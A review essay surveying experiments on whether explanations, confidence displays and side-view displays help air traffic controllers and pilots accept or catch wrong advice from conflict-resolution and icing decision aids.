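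Another Delft experiment, *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (Jans, Borst and colleagues, 2019), compared two ways of explaining advisories to 16 participants. One group's display stated the variables that the aid used to generate its advisories, and the other group's display let participants infer them. The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration.

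The group shown explicit reasons received more short-term collision alerts, possibly because the display distracted them. However, the aid was also active for longer in that group, and with so few people, the groups may have differed in skill from the start. Both groups could preview the aid's solution alongside their own, which would have made the two easy to compare, but neither made full use of this. An explanation of a surprising advisory should help a controller make that comparison.

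Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, tested 12 aerospace students. Transparency had no main effect on acceptance, but its effect depended on the geometry of the conflict. This is a reason to be careful with MAHALO, which had only two geometries. Because the participants were students, the study is weaker evidence about working controllers, and the researchers proposed a larger experiment with professionals. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes a study in which undergraduates with three hours of training chose altitude changes 72% of the time and heading changes only 9%, a pattern unlike that of professionals.

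The Delft master's thesis *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments* describes a test with fifteen controllers from the Maastricht control centre, using static traffic. The controllers could follow the aid's plans and reasoning from its visual explanations, but their opinions of the display correlated with their general attitudes to new technology. Favourable ratings may therefore reflect those attitudes as much as the explanations themselves.

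### Later accounts of MAHALO

Later reports on MAHALO add no new experiment and do not overturn the main result, but they differ on the number of controllers. Cocchioni and colleagues give both 35 and 36, and Linköping University gives 36. The 1,296 training examples equal 36 conflicts for each of 36 people, so two controllers may have attended only the first session.

*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, again reports no strong effect of transparency and effects of conformance that went in different directions. It also mentions that the advice itself can add work. Besides finding a solution, a controller with an aid may have to work out what the aid proposes and compare the two. An explanation can shorten or lengthen that comparison.

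Even good explanations would leave some mismatches between the advisories and controllers' preferences. MAHALO's advisories always moved one aircraft, whereas some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. These controllers could fully understand an advisory and still want a different solution.

Researchers have since mostly tried to make the advice itself suit controllers better. The 2025 survey describes a comparison of three kinds of advisory: one close to the controller's habits, one that minimised travel time, and one in between. Controllers liked the first best and the compromise almost as much. The survey also warns that advice designed to win acceptance may become too persuasive, which researchers in air traffic control have not studied much.

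Cocchioni and colleagues go further than their results allow. They conclude that personalised advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefits, and that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required". But Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in scenario A, and "the right thing" in this study mostly meant what the controller would have done anyway. An experiment would need planted errors to test whether an explanation helps when a personalised aid copies a controller's mistake.

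## Why did experienced controllers prefer advice without an explanation?

In ARTIMATION, a European project that ran alongside MAHALO, all 11 experienced controllers preferred to see the aid's solution on its own. They said they could decide faster that way than with either of two explanation displays. A later analysis of the same experiment concluded that one of those displays, a heat map, reduced mental effort and made people more willing to use the aid. The two analyses conflict on willingness to use the aid, and neither measured decision speed.

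### The participants and the aid

The tests took place between July and October 2022, according to CORDIS. The researchers ran them at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, and recruited 21 people through the school and their own contacts. Seven of the 11 experts were instructors there, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The experts averaged 15 years of experience, mostly with en-route traffic. The 10 students had almost finished their training and were about to join a control centre.

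The aid was the genetic algorithm described earlier, which searches for a solution to each conflict and does not learn from past traffic or controllers. Each candidate solution is a set of routes, some of them changed. The program scores each set on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many orders the controller would have to give. Hurter and colleagues, who published the first full analysis in 2024, do not mention deliberately including any wrong solutions.

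### The three displays

The simplest display, which the researchers called the black box, showed only the solution: each aircraft's route in its own colour, numbered turning points, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. In an example from *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), one aircraft turns twice, the other keeps its course, and they pass 7.2 nautical miles apart.

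In MAHALO, that distance appeared only in the fullest explanation, and the project's guidelines suggest that the distance alone is enough when time is short. ARTIMATION therefore compared a little explanation with a lot, so the preference for the bare solution does not show that controllers want no explanation at all.

The heat map added coloured areas to the solution. The researchers sorted routes that the algorithm had tried by whether they kept the aircraft more than 7 miles apart. They blurred each route into a band with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve that makes the band densest along the route. At a distance d from a straight route, the density is proportional to exp(−d²/2w²), where w sets the width of the band. The density falls to 61% of its peak at distance w and to 14% at 2w. Adding the bands together produces a solid area wherever many routes run close together, green for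 the safe routes and red for the others.

A controller reads the map by finding the aircraft's current position, where its green area starts, and following the colours forward. In one example with three aircraft, the first could continue straight ahead or turn left, while the other two had to turn left. Controllers can also see how long a turn can wait and check whether a different turn would be safe.

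Green and red sometimes overlap because a route may be safe only if the other aircraft turns far enough, but the colours alone don't show how far that is. The solution space diagram covers every heading, but the heat map covers only what the search tried, so its blank areas may also be safe. Since the colours change at 7 miles of separation, some red routes would still keep the aircraft 5 miles apart, which is what en-route rules usually require.

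The storyboard replaced the single picture with the sequence of images described earlier. For a controller who did not act right away, it included a "limit solution" that still worked but brought the aircraft close to the minimum separation (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022, *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*).

### Half a minute with nothing else to do

Participants saw three scenarios with each display, the first as a warm-up. To create the scenarios, the researchers moved traffic recorded in 2016 to a fictional sector and made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic. After watching the traffic, participants had to spend between 30 and 60 seconds with the display.

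Because of that minimum, the experiment could not measure differences in speed below half a minute. Someone who understood the bare solution in 8 seconds and someone who needed 25 seconds to understand the heat map would both have had to look for the full 30. No other aircraft needed attention in the meantime. When the experts said that the bare solution was faster, they were mostly predicting how it would work in a real sector. They were well qualified to make that prediction, but the experiment did not test it.

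*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment a low-fidelity simulation, whereas Cartocci and colleagues describe the simulator as high-fidelity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the room reproduced an en-route control position but the participants watched a video and drew on a screen instead of controlling the traffic.

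### Ratings and interviews

In the 2024 analysis, participants rated the bare solution as more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the display really had no effect. The main comparisons between displays were:

| Rating | All 21 participants | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Bare solution above heat map (p = .033) and storyboard (p < .001) | Bare solution above heat map (p = .021) and storyboard (p = .002) |
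| Ease of use | Bare solution above storyboard (p = .049) | Bare solution above storyboard (p < .001) |
| Understanding | Bare solution above storyboard (p = .030) | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference | Not reported separately |

The explanations were mainly meant to improve understanding, but people who saw the storyboard said they understood the solution less well, even though they had more information about it. Trust did not rise either, although some experts said they would need more training and more information about the algorithm before they could trust it.

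Hurter and colleagues also give average ratings in tables but don't say whose they are. Nearly all the averages are multiples of one ninth, such as 3.22 and 3.78, which suggests nine people rather than 21. The 2022 paper describes a one-hour test of the same displays with nine controllers, so the averages may come from that group. The significance tests are safer evidence, although there were many of them and a p-value of .033 is not strong on its own.

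The interviews were clearer. All 11 experts preferred the solution without an explanation, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. They were talking to the team that had built the explanations, so they probably weren't just being polite. But they were only neutral about using the unexplained solution in future, and they did not want to use the two versions with explanations.

Students rated all three displays as more acceptable than the experts did, and also gave higher ratings for trust, ease of use and the expected effect on their work. The choice of display did not significantly affect how acceptable students found the aid. Asked which they would use in future, six students chose the bare solution, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Both analyses nevertheless report that students generally favoured the heat map, perhaps because more of them liked its appearance than wanted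 to work with it.

The students' higher ratings are difficult to interpret. The students were on average 19 years younger than the experts, had fewer habits to change, and were rating a tool built partly by staff at their own school. According to Hurter and colleagues, experts tended to prefer their own solution unless the aid's was better, while students considered both equally. The students' openness would help when the aid was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show whether their higher trust was better or worse calibrated.

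### The experts' reasons

Besides speed, participants liked the bare solution because it resembled the tools they already used and covered little of the radar screen. They worried that the heat map could hide important information. Their fear of cognitive tunnelling concerned the storyboard in particular, which contained more than they would have time to study in en-route work.

The displays may also have shown which routes were safe without explaining why the aid recommended one of them. Experienced controllers said they sometimes moved several aircraft so that no single flight bore the whole delay. The algorithm tended to move fewer, and one of its criteria penalizes every order. Suppose one solution turns a single aircraft by 20 degrees and another turns two aircraft by 10 degrees each. That criterion favors the first solution, and an expert who wants to share the delay has a reason to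 choose the second, but the heat map may show both as green. The experts said they were unsure which parameters the aid used, and a label such as "fewest orders" might have told them more in less time.

Most participants thought the aid's solutions were good, but said that a solution different from their own made them think twice about their plan. Students mentioned this more often than experts. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution that was not his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong. These problems come mainly from receiving advice at all, and the ratings don't show whether an explanation reduced or increased them.

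Participants saw little use for the aid when only two aircraft were in conflict. They thought a solution without an explanation could help with three or more, but considered the heat map and storyboard less suitable for such conflicts. Each extra aircraft adds more coloured areas to the map or more steps to the storyboard. But solutions that involve several aircraft are also the hardest to check without help.

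Controllers who liked the heat map valued the freedom to devise their own solution and allow for things the algorithm might not account for, such as turbulence. One controller found the shape of a green area easier to remember than a number of degrees. These advantages depend on having time to study the map, and its supporters agreed that it would take longer to analyse in complex conflicts.

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a controller has to decide very quickly, and using them for training or for reviewing unexpected behaviour afterwards. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise recommend transparency for work without tight time limits, such as planning. The advice is sensible, but it is based on what controllers expected to happen. Some of their objections might also fade with practice, since they had only brief training on displays that were new to them.

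### A later analysis with a different conclusion

Cartocci and colleagues analysed data from the same 21 people again, in a paper accepted in November 2025. They left out the storyboard and used one scenario for each of the other two displays. They concluded that the heat map increased willingness to use the aid and reduced mental workload.

| | 2024 analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Bare solution, heat map, storyboard | Bare solution, heat map |
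| Scenarios analysed per display | Two | One |
| Wanting to use the tool and liking its interface, combined | Higher for the bare solution (p = .033) | Described as higher for the heat map (p = .048) |
| Workload from brain activity | Not reported | Lower with the heat map (p = .034) |
| Experts' preference in interviews | Bare solution | Bare solution |

The first analysis reports acceptability and the second reports willingness to use, but both terms refer to the same two questions, whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. The results point in opposite directions, and the differences in method do not explain why. Participants answered these questions once for each display, so the number of scenarios should not matter. Dropping the storyboard can change the p-value, but not which of the other two displays has the higher average. If both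 analyses used the same answers, one of them reports the direction incorrectly.

The later test (F(1,19) = 4.453) shows that the ratings differed, but an F value has no sign, so it doesn't indicate which display was rated higher. The text gives no averages, so the direction can only be taken from the charts and their description. Swapped labels, a mistake in the 2024 analysis, or a difference in whose answers each analysis included could each have produced the conflict.

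The direction of the effect reported in 2024 is more likely to be right, at least for the experts, because it agrees with what they said in the interviews. The later paper also reports, in its summary of those interviews, that experts favoured the solution without an explanation. However, its statistical test found no sign that the heat map affected experts' willingness differently from students'.

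Cartocci and colleagues say the project's data are in an online repository. Anyone with access to the individual answers could settle the matter by averaging the two ratings for each display. The project's validation report, *D6.2Validation report_Artimation* (2022), may also contain these averages, but the repository restricts access to that file.

### What the brain measurements can show

The workload result comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It uses the ratio

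workload index = theta at the front of the head / alpha further back.

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. When a task takes more mental effort, theta usually rises at the front of the head and alpha falls further back, which raises the index. The frequencies vary between people, so the researchers first recorded each participant for a minute with eyes closed to find their alpha peak. For a peak at 10 cycles per second, theta runs from 4 to 8 and alpha from 8 to 12.

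The index was lower with the heat map (F(1,19) = 5.221, p = .034), and the reduction was similar for experts and students. The effect was small compared with the differences between people, which account for more than 90% of the variation in the index. The display accounts for 1.6% of the total variation, or about a fifth of the variation within individuals.

The statistical evidence for this result is also fairly weak. The later analysis tested the heat map's effect on four outcomes, so a strict correction would require a p-value below .0125. Neither the workload effect nor the willingness effect meets that threshold. Cartocci and colleagues had hypothesized both effects, which supports using a less strict correction, but they describe their results as exploratory and call for larger samples.

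If the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily contradict the experts. The heat map may save the effort of imagining where each route leads, and people in this experiment had time to benefit from that. The index measures how hard someone is working at a given moment, but a busy controller also cares about how long the work lasts. In a hypothetical case, one display takes 8 seconds at an effort of 10 units, for a total of 80, and another takes 15 seconds at an effort of 8, for a total of 120. The second display would have the lower index but take more work overall, and other aircraft would wait nearly twice as long for attention.

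The acceptance index, called approach-withdrawal, is alpha at the right front of the head minus alpha at the left front. Higher values are supposed to indicate that a person is drawn towards something. In the 2024 analysis, the experts' average was higher for the storyboard than for the bare solution, the reverse of their stated preference, but the difference was not significant (p = .088). Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts first reacted favourably to the storyboard, then changed their minds when they thought about using it at work. Even if that is true, their considered judgement is the better guide to whether the display belongs in a control room.

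Neither index measures whether a decision was right. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that displays like the heat map could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but they acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors. Low workload, like a fast response, can mean that the display has made checking easier or that the person has stopped checking. Finding a fault in a plausible solution may take extra effort, which would raise the index just when the explanation was helping. In the expected-value model, the EEG result could help to estimate how much attention an explanation takes, but not h, the increase in correct rejections.

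## Do explanations help controllers catch wrong advice?

Few experiments have tested a conflict aid that fails alongside a display that could reveal the failure. In a Singapore experiment, a side view of the traffic helped people with control experience recover from an aid's first mistake. In a Delft experiment, a display that let people trace each red zone to the aircraft that caused it helped them find a faulty position report, but did not clearly lead them to reject more wrong advice. Both displays showed the traffic but not the aid's reasons for its advice.

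Both kinds of failure could happen in a control centre. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists incorrect input data and solutions that resolve one conflict but create another among the ways an air traffic aid can fail.

### Advice that creates a second conflict

Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied the second of these failures. Suppose two aircraft are converging at 31,000 feet, and the aid advises one to climb to 33,000. The climb avoids the other aircraft, but a third is about to cross at 33,000. A radar screen shows traffic from above and gives altitude only as a number in each aircraft's label, so the controller has to notice that two of the numbers will match when the paths cross. The vertical situation display shows the traffic from the side, with altitude plotted along the route, so the controller can see the recommended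 climb run into the third aircraft's path.

In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) pooled two of the Nanyang experiments. All 48 participants had experience of air traffic control, and half had the vertical display. They handled several blocks of traffic with an aid that gave only correct advisories, and then it gave its first wrong one. The failing version was wrong in one trial out of six. Participants succeeded if they resolved the conflict without losing separation.

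Wickens concentrated on the first failure because people handle it worst. Someone who has seen only correct advice has little reason to expect a mistake, and may no longer be following the traffic closely enough to notice one. In another experiment he describes, people moved a simulated robotic arm with accurate guidance for six trials, and on the seventh the guidance line led into a table. Those who had an autopilot follow the line coped worse than those who steered along it themselves. Wickens argues that an aid that does more of the work helps more when it is right but does more harm when it is wrong.

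Performance dropped in a similar way when the conflict aid first failed, but the drop was much smaller for people who had the vertical display. When the aid was right, the display improved performance only a little.

Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, found that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with doing the task manually. These figures measure the value of having an aid, so they are not evidence for adding an explanation to it. The vertical display also reduced workload, and when the aid first failed, the display offset the loss of performance by 30%.

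The 30% figure is ambiguous. Suppose success fell from 90% to 60% when the aid first failed. Recovering 30% of that loss would raise success to 69%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would return it to 90%. Wickens's description of a large reduction fits the second reading better.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each person can have only one first failure, so even 48 people provide just 24 responses per group. If 60% succeeded without the display and 90% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 53 percentage points.

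Even so, this comes closer than MAHALO or ARTIMATION to measuring h, the increase in correct rejections. It doesn't measure h exactly, because a controller can also succeed by accepting the climb and then steering the aircraft clear of the third one. Testing a first failure also reduces the base-rate problem, since participants have not learned to expect frequent mistakes.

Wickens attributes the benefit to situation awareness, a person's knowledge of where the traffic is and what it will do next. He measured it with questions about details such as the relative altitude of a particular flight, and people with the vertical display answered more of them correctly. However, the display raised awareness more when the aid was always right, but helped performance more when the aid failed. Controllers may need the extra awareness only when something goes wrong. They may also have seen the second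 conflict simply by looking at the display when the advisory appeared.

In another Nanyang study, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested novices and professionals under different traffic loads. Both the aid and the vertical display improved performance and awareness, even when the aid was imperfect. This makes it less likely that the display helps only experts or only in light traffic. But overall performance with an unreliable aid includes the times it was right, which can hide poor responses to its mistakes.

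An aid can be worth having even if users miss some of those mistakes. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (2017), the same group concluded that a conflict aid helps as long as its reliability stays above a threshold. Wickens puts the threshold at about 75% for aids that detect conflicts.

### One view or four

More information about the traffic did not bring more benefit. Trapsilawati and Chen (2017), in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness*, tested 30 controllers from Singapore's civil aviation authority and air force, who averaged just over four years' experience. One group had only the usual radar, one also had the vertical display, and one had a trajectory display with four panels, for speed, position, climb rate and altitude. Every controller worked with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid and no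 aid. Traffic density was 60 aircraft, and the aid gave its advice two minutes before a conflict.

| Display | Workload rating (0–100) | Questions about the traffic answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 73.7 | 58.8% |
| Radar and vertical display | 61.9 | 71.9% |
| Radar and four panels | 67.4 | 57.1% |

The vertical display lowered workload compared with radar alone (p = .02), and its advantage in awareness fell just short of significance (p = .06). The four panels made no significant difference to either, even though one of them showed altitude. Trapsilawati and Chen plausibly attribute this to information overload. But workload differed by only 5.5 points between the vertical display and the four panels, less than the nonsignificant 6.3-point difference between the four panels and radar alone. The evidence against the four panels therefore comes mostly from the awareness results.

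These averages combine all three aid conditions, so they don't show whether either display helped controllers catch wrong advice. The vertical display also showed an aircraft's profile only after the controller selected that aircraft. This keeps the screen clear, but the third aircraft in the earlier example would appear only if the controller thought to select it.

### Checking the traffic instead of the reasons

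An aid might justify the climb to 33,000 feet with the reason "clears the other aircraft by 2,000 feet", which is true even though the advice is wrong. If the aid's calculation left out the third aircraft, its explanation will not mention it. A display of the physical constraints, such as the side view or the solution space diagram, can show the third aircraft whether or not the aid's calculation included it, so the controller can check the advice independently.

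Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the difference clearer:

odds that the advice is wrong, after looking = odds before × (chance of seeing this if the advice is wrong / chance of seeing this if it is right)

If the aid gives an equally plausible reason for right and wrong advice, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the reason should not change the controller's mind. If a side view shows a second conflict for 80% of wrong advisories and seems to show one for 5% of right ones, the ratio is 16. When one advisory in six is wrong, seeing a second conflict raises the odds that the advice is wrong from 1:5 to 16:5, a probability of about 76%. When one in a hundred is wrong, the probability is only about 14%, which is still a good reason to look again.

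A stated reason can also help a controller catch wrong advice if it includes something the controller can check. For example, "Avoids traffic at 31,000 feet" would expose a mistake if the controller knew that the traffic had already descended. But the controller has to know or look up the correct altitude, because the explanation doesn't supply it.

### When the diagram is wrong too

A constraint display can also mislead if its own data are faulty. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015), a master's thesis at Delft, tested this with the solution space diagram. The diagram is an ecological interface, which shows the limits of a task so that people can reason from them.

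In the simulation, the main screen showed positions from radar, while the diagram and the advice used positions that the aircraft broadcast. In the failure runs, one aircraft's broadcasts put it 7.5 miles behind its true position. The diagram therefore drew a red zone in the wrong place and showed a gap that did not exist, and the advice was to send another aircraft into that gap. The diagram and the advice agreed because both had the same error, so participants had to compare the diagram with the radar to find the error.

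The false gap can be large. If an aircraft is 20 miles away and its reported position is 7.5 miles off, perpendicular to the line of sight, the diagram draws the cone of forbidden relative directions arctan(7.5/20), or 20.6 degrees, out of place. The true cone extends 14.5 degrees to either side of its center, and the drawn cone extends 13.5 degrees. The two overlap by only about 7.5 degrees, so more than 21 of the 29 forbidden degrees look safe. At 50 miles, a similar share looks safe, but the cone is only 8.5 degrees out of place. Bijsterbosch found such errors almost impossible to see at long range, and therefore used conflicts less than a minute from a loss of separation.

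The 16 participants were students and researchers in aerospace engineering, not professional controllers. All of them had the diagram, and half could also click on a red zone to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. They had 30 seconds to accept or refuse each advisory before the aid carried it out automatically, and the traffic moved at three times normal speed. Three of the four advisories in each failure run were wrong, for a total of 6 wrong advisories out of 16 in the measured runs. Participants knew that position errors could occur and had seen examples in training, so the study did not test how they would respond to a first failure.

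People with the highlighting identified the faulty aircraft more often, in both simple traffic (p = .027) and complex traffic (p = .022). Both groups could tell that something was wrong, so the highlighting mainly helped people work out which aircraft was responsible. The Delft group later reanalysed the data with a stricter standard that also required participants to explain what the error was. The difference was then significant only in complex traffic (p = .046).

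Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions. The group with highlighting refused more of the wrong advisories, but the difference was not significant. Both groups accepted wrong advice quite often, partly because of the simulator's rules. Participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory, and many accepted the advice just to get control and then gave their own instruction. Refusing a conflict advisory also required at least two more instructions, compared with one if they accepted. Acceptance in this experiment is therefore a poor measure of overreliance.

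Others misread the fault, thinking the reported position was to one side of the aircraft's track when it was behind the aircraft. That made the advice look inefficient but safe, so they accepted it, adjusted it, and had to intervene again later.

Only three people refused nearly all the wrong advice. Two of them had the highlighting, and both mostly used it by clicking on red zones to see which aircraft caused them. Nobody had taught them this method, and three of the eight people who had the highlighting never clicked on a zone in the measured runs. Training might therefore increase the benefit.

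Checking probably took longer with the highlighting. Bijsterbosch reports slower responses (p = .051), although the reported F value is far too large for that p-value. In the later analysis, the highlighting significantly slowed responses in only one of four conditions, simple traffic with a fault, where people also opened more diagrams. Faults raised workload ratings, but the highlighting did not significantly change them.

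### Faults in the aid's judgement

An aid can also give advice that is safe but poor. The sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon were part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The marks on relevant aircraft had shown that Hawk was too cautious about a slow catch-up. But Hawk also kept assigning headings to another aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. Controllers recognised this as excessive control but could not understand the reason, even with the marks.

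Controllers found Falcon harder to interpret than Hawk, although Falcon's display showed complete plans. These plans account even for aircraft that affect the one being controlled only indirectly. One controller valued seeing what Falcon intended but called it "a lot to interpret". Falcon's reasoning is also more complicated than Hawk's, so the difficulty may come as much from the reasoning as from the amount of information on the screen.

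The controllers also lost trust when they saw a weakness repeated. In one case, an aid repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and they grew more negative about it with each failure. This wariness could help them catch its next mistake, but it could also lead them to reject correct advice.

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched. This method can reveal how people find a fault, but it doesn't measure detection rates or response times, and the study had no comparison without the marks. The mistake in the slow catch-up example was also relatively easy to find, because the unnecessary mark was visible on the screen, whereas if an aid overlooks an aircraft, the controller has to notice that a mark is missing.

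### Which information helps most

The experiments differ too much to rank the displays by the size of their effects:

| Displayed information | Failure and frequency | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view of altitudes (Wickens) | Climb into a second conflict, 1 trial in 6 | 48 people with control experience | Much smaller loss of performance at the first failure |
| Links between red zones and aircraft (Bijsterbosch) | Position 7.5 miles off, 6 of 16 advisories wrong | 16 students and researchers | Better diagnosis, no clear change in refusals |
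| Relevant aircraft and plans (Procter and colleagues) | Overcautious or clumsy control, not counted | Controllers observing | Some faults noticed and explained |

The side view has the best support because it improved the outcome that matters, which is keeping aircraft apart after the aid has failed. The evidence is moderate at most, because it comes from one research group and the display pictured altitude information that the radar showed only as numbers. It would probably help less in a control centre that already had a good side view. The Delft result is weaker evidence about decisions, but it indicates that a constraint display can expose faulty data only if the user can compare the data with a second source.

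None of these experiments compared a constraint display with a written reason for the same wrong advice. The argument that the display is better for catching mistakes is strong when the aid has overlooked an aircraft, but it is untested. A direct test would give one group of controllers the side view and another the aid's stated reason, let both work with a reliable aid for some time, and then have the aid give advice that would send an aircraft into a second conflict.

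## What helps pilots when they have only seconds to respond?

Pilots stalled less often in simulated icing when they could see how confident a decision aid was from moment to moment. They could use this indication to decide when to doubt the aid. In a collision-avoidance experiment, pilots liked more detailed traffic displays but followed fewer commands and had more near misses when using them. Those displays gave pilots information they could use to make their own plans.

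### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

The danger from ice depends on its size, shape and location, according to Ranaudo's *Simulating Encounters With ICE* (2016). In the worst cases, ice causes a stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over a surface and much of the lift disappears.

If the wing stalls, the pilot adds power and lowers the nose to reduce the angle at which the wing meets the air. The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, normally pushes the tail down to keep the nose up. If it stalls, the nose drops, often just after the pilot has extended the flaps. The pilot then generally has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. The exact procedure depends on the aircraft, but moving the controls the wrong way can make either stall worse.

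Pilots often have little evidence about which kind of ice has formed on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of pilots at nine regional airlines. Of the 386 who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, though this figure is rough because only about 6% of the questionnaires came back. Pilots could not see every surface, especially the tailplane. An autopilot can hide other clues by adjusting the controls as the aircraft's performance gets worse.

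Bragg and his co-authors were designing a system that would estimate the effect of ice from how the aircraft flew, because ice thickness is a poor predictor of that effect. Deters, Dimock and Selig later demonstrated parts of the system in a simulator with two fictional emergencies modelled on past ones: a tailplane stall during a steep descent and a sudden roll during an emergency approach.

### A diagnosis or a command

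The system could present its results in two ways. A status display describes the icing and leaves the response to the crew. A command display recommends an action, so the crew does not have to work one out from the diagnosis.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested status and command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine: one with the status display, one with the command display, and a baseline group. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

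Accurate information helped pilots handle icing with either display. When the information was inaccurate, pilots handled it worse than the baseline group did, especially if the display gave commands or the icing was unfamiliar.

If the aid reports ice on the tailplane when it is actually on the wing, a pilot with the status display still has to choose a response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it would with tailplane ice. A pilot who sees only "pull back" can respond without making that choice. This fits Wickens's argument that the more work an aid does, the more harm it causes when it is wrong. But pilots with the status display also did worse than the baseline group when the diagnosis was wrong, so choosing their own response gave them only limited protection.

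Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. But commands can be better even with an imperfect aid if they save valuable time. Suppose a right command is 1 unit better than a right diagnosis, and a wrong command is 9 units worse than a wrong diagnosis. Commands are then better on average if the aid is wrong less than 10% of the time. If right commands have no advantage over right diagnoses, status displays are better at any error rate.

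No group saw a command and the diagnosis together, so the experiment can't show whether adding a reason would have made the wrong commands less harmful. Each group also had only nine pilots, so one or two unusually good or bad pilots could noticeably change the comparison between the displays.

### Confidence that changes during the approach

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a different addition, a display of the aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network icing aid. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its current confidence, which the display updated continuously.

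The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The reversals are especially relevant when the advice is wrong. A pilot who has pulled back for a tailplane stall and sees no improvement must choose between pulling harder and trying the opposite. Low or falling confidence is a reason to try the opposite. If the original advice was wrong, the pilot who does so has correctly rejected it, though late. This is possible only if the icing encounter leaves enough time for a second attempt.

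The reduction in stalls already accounts for any stalls caused by looking at the indication instead of the flight instruments, so the indication was worth looking at, at least for avoiding stalls. It could still have distracted pilots from work that has little effect on stalls, such as listening to the radio.

Pilots can read a trend in confidence faster than a reason because they need only its level and direction. "Confidence 80% and falling" can appear as a line on a small graph, much like the needles that pilots already scan. A pilot given a reason such as "elevator response suggests tailplane ice" has to read it, recall what it implies and compare it with how the aircraft feels, but the reason gives the pilot something to check.

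An invented example shows how the faster indication could help. Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 encounters, and a pilot has time to check only half of its advice. A good confidence indication marks 50 pieces of advice as high confidence, with 45 of them right, and the other 50 as low confidence, with 25 right. If the pilot checks only the low-confidence advice, 5 mistakes go unchecked.

If the confidence indication is meaningless, high-confidence and low-confidence advice are each right 70% of the time. The pilot then leaves 15 mistakes unchecked, three times as many as with a meaningful indication, while believing that the high-confidence advice is safer. Worse, the confidence could be highest when the aid is wrong, and the pilot would then spend time checking the right advice and quickly follow the wrong advice.

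Bragg and colleagues designed a neural network that estimated the severity of icing from measurements such as speed, angle of attack and control positions. It was almost always accurate in simulations. But the researchers took the training data from the same 230 simulated flights they used to test it, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in conditions outside that data.

They also found that long atmospheric waves can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. The simulated aircraft could take about one to three minutes to fly through the sinking air in such a wave. If a network misclassified the wave as ice, its confidence score might stay high throughout, and the trend would give the pilot no reason for doubt. The aircraft's response to its controls might help distinguish the wave from ice, but the researchers had not yet found a reliable way to do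 this.

The estimate would also lag behind sudden changes because the network averaged its measurements over five seconds. This lag matters little while ice builds up over several minutes, but it matters much more once a stall has begun.

Confidence can also fluctuate for good reasons. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people need to adjust their trust when an aid's performance changes or its advice conflicts with other information. The icing experiment supports this for pilots in one task. But pilots may not want to adjust their trust under pressure. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a small study of diversion aids, pilots refused to calibrate their trust during an emergency and wanted an aid guaranteed to be trustworthy.

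A confidence display takes up visual attention even when it is quick to read, so the Illinois project also tried using vibration to signal when icing began, where it was and how severe it was. Bragg and colleagues report promising results from a simulator study with 24 pilots. Vibration could direct a pilot's attention to the tailplane without adding anything to the screen, but it could not explain much.

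### Why a collision command comes without a reason

TCAS II is a widely used airborne collision avoidance system, and pilots should normally start to follow its commands within 5 seconds.

Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, explain that TCAS II's calculations assume the pilot will start to pull up or push over within 5 seconds, at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and then keep to the commanded vertical speed for as long as the command remains on the display.

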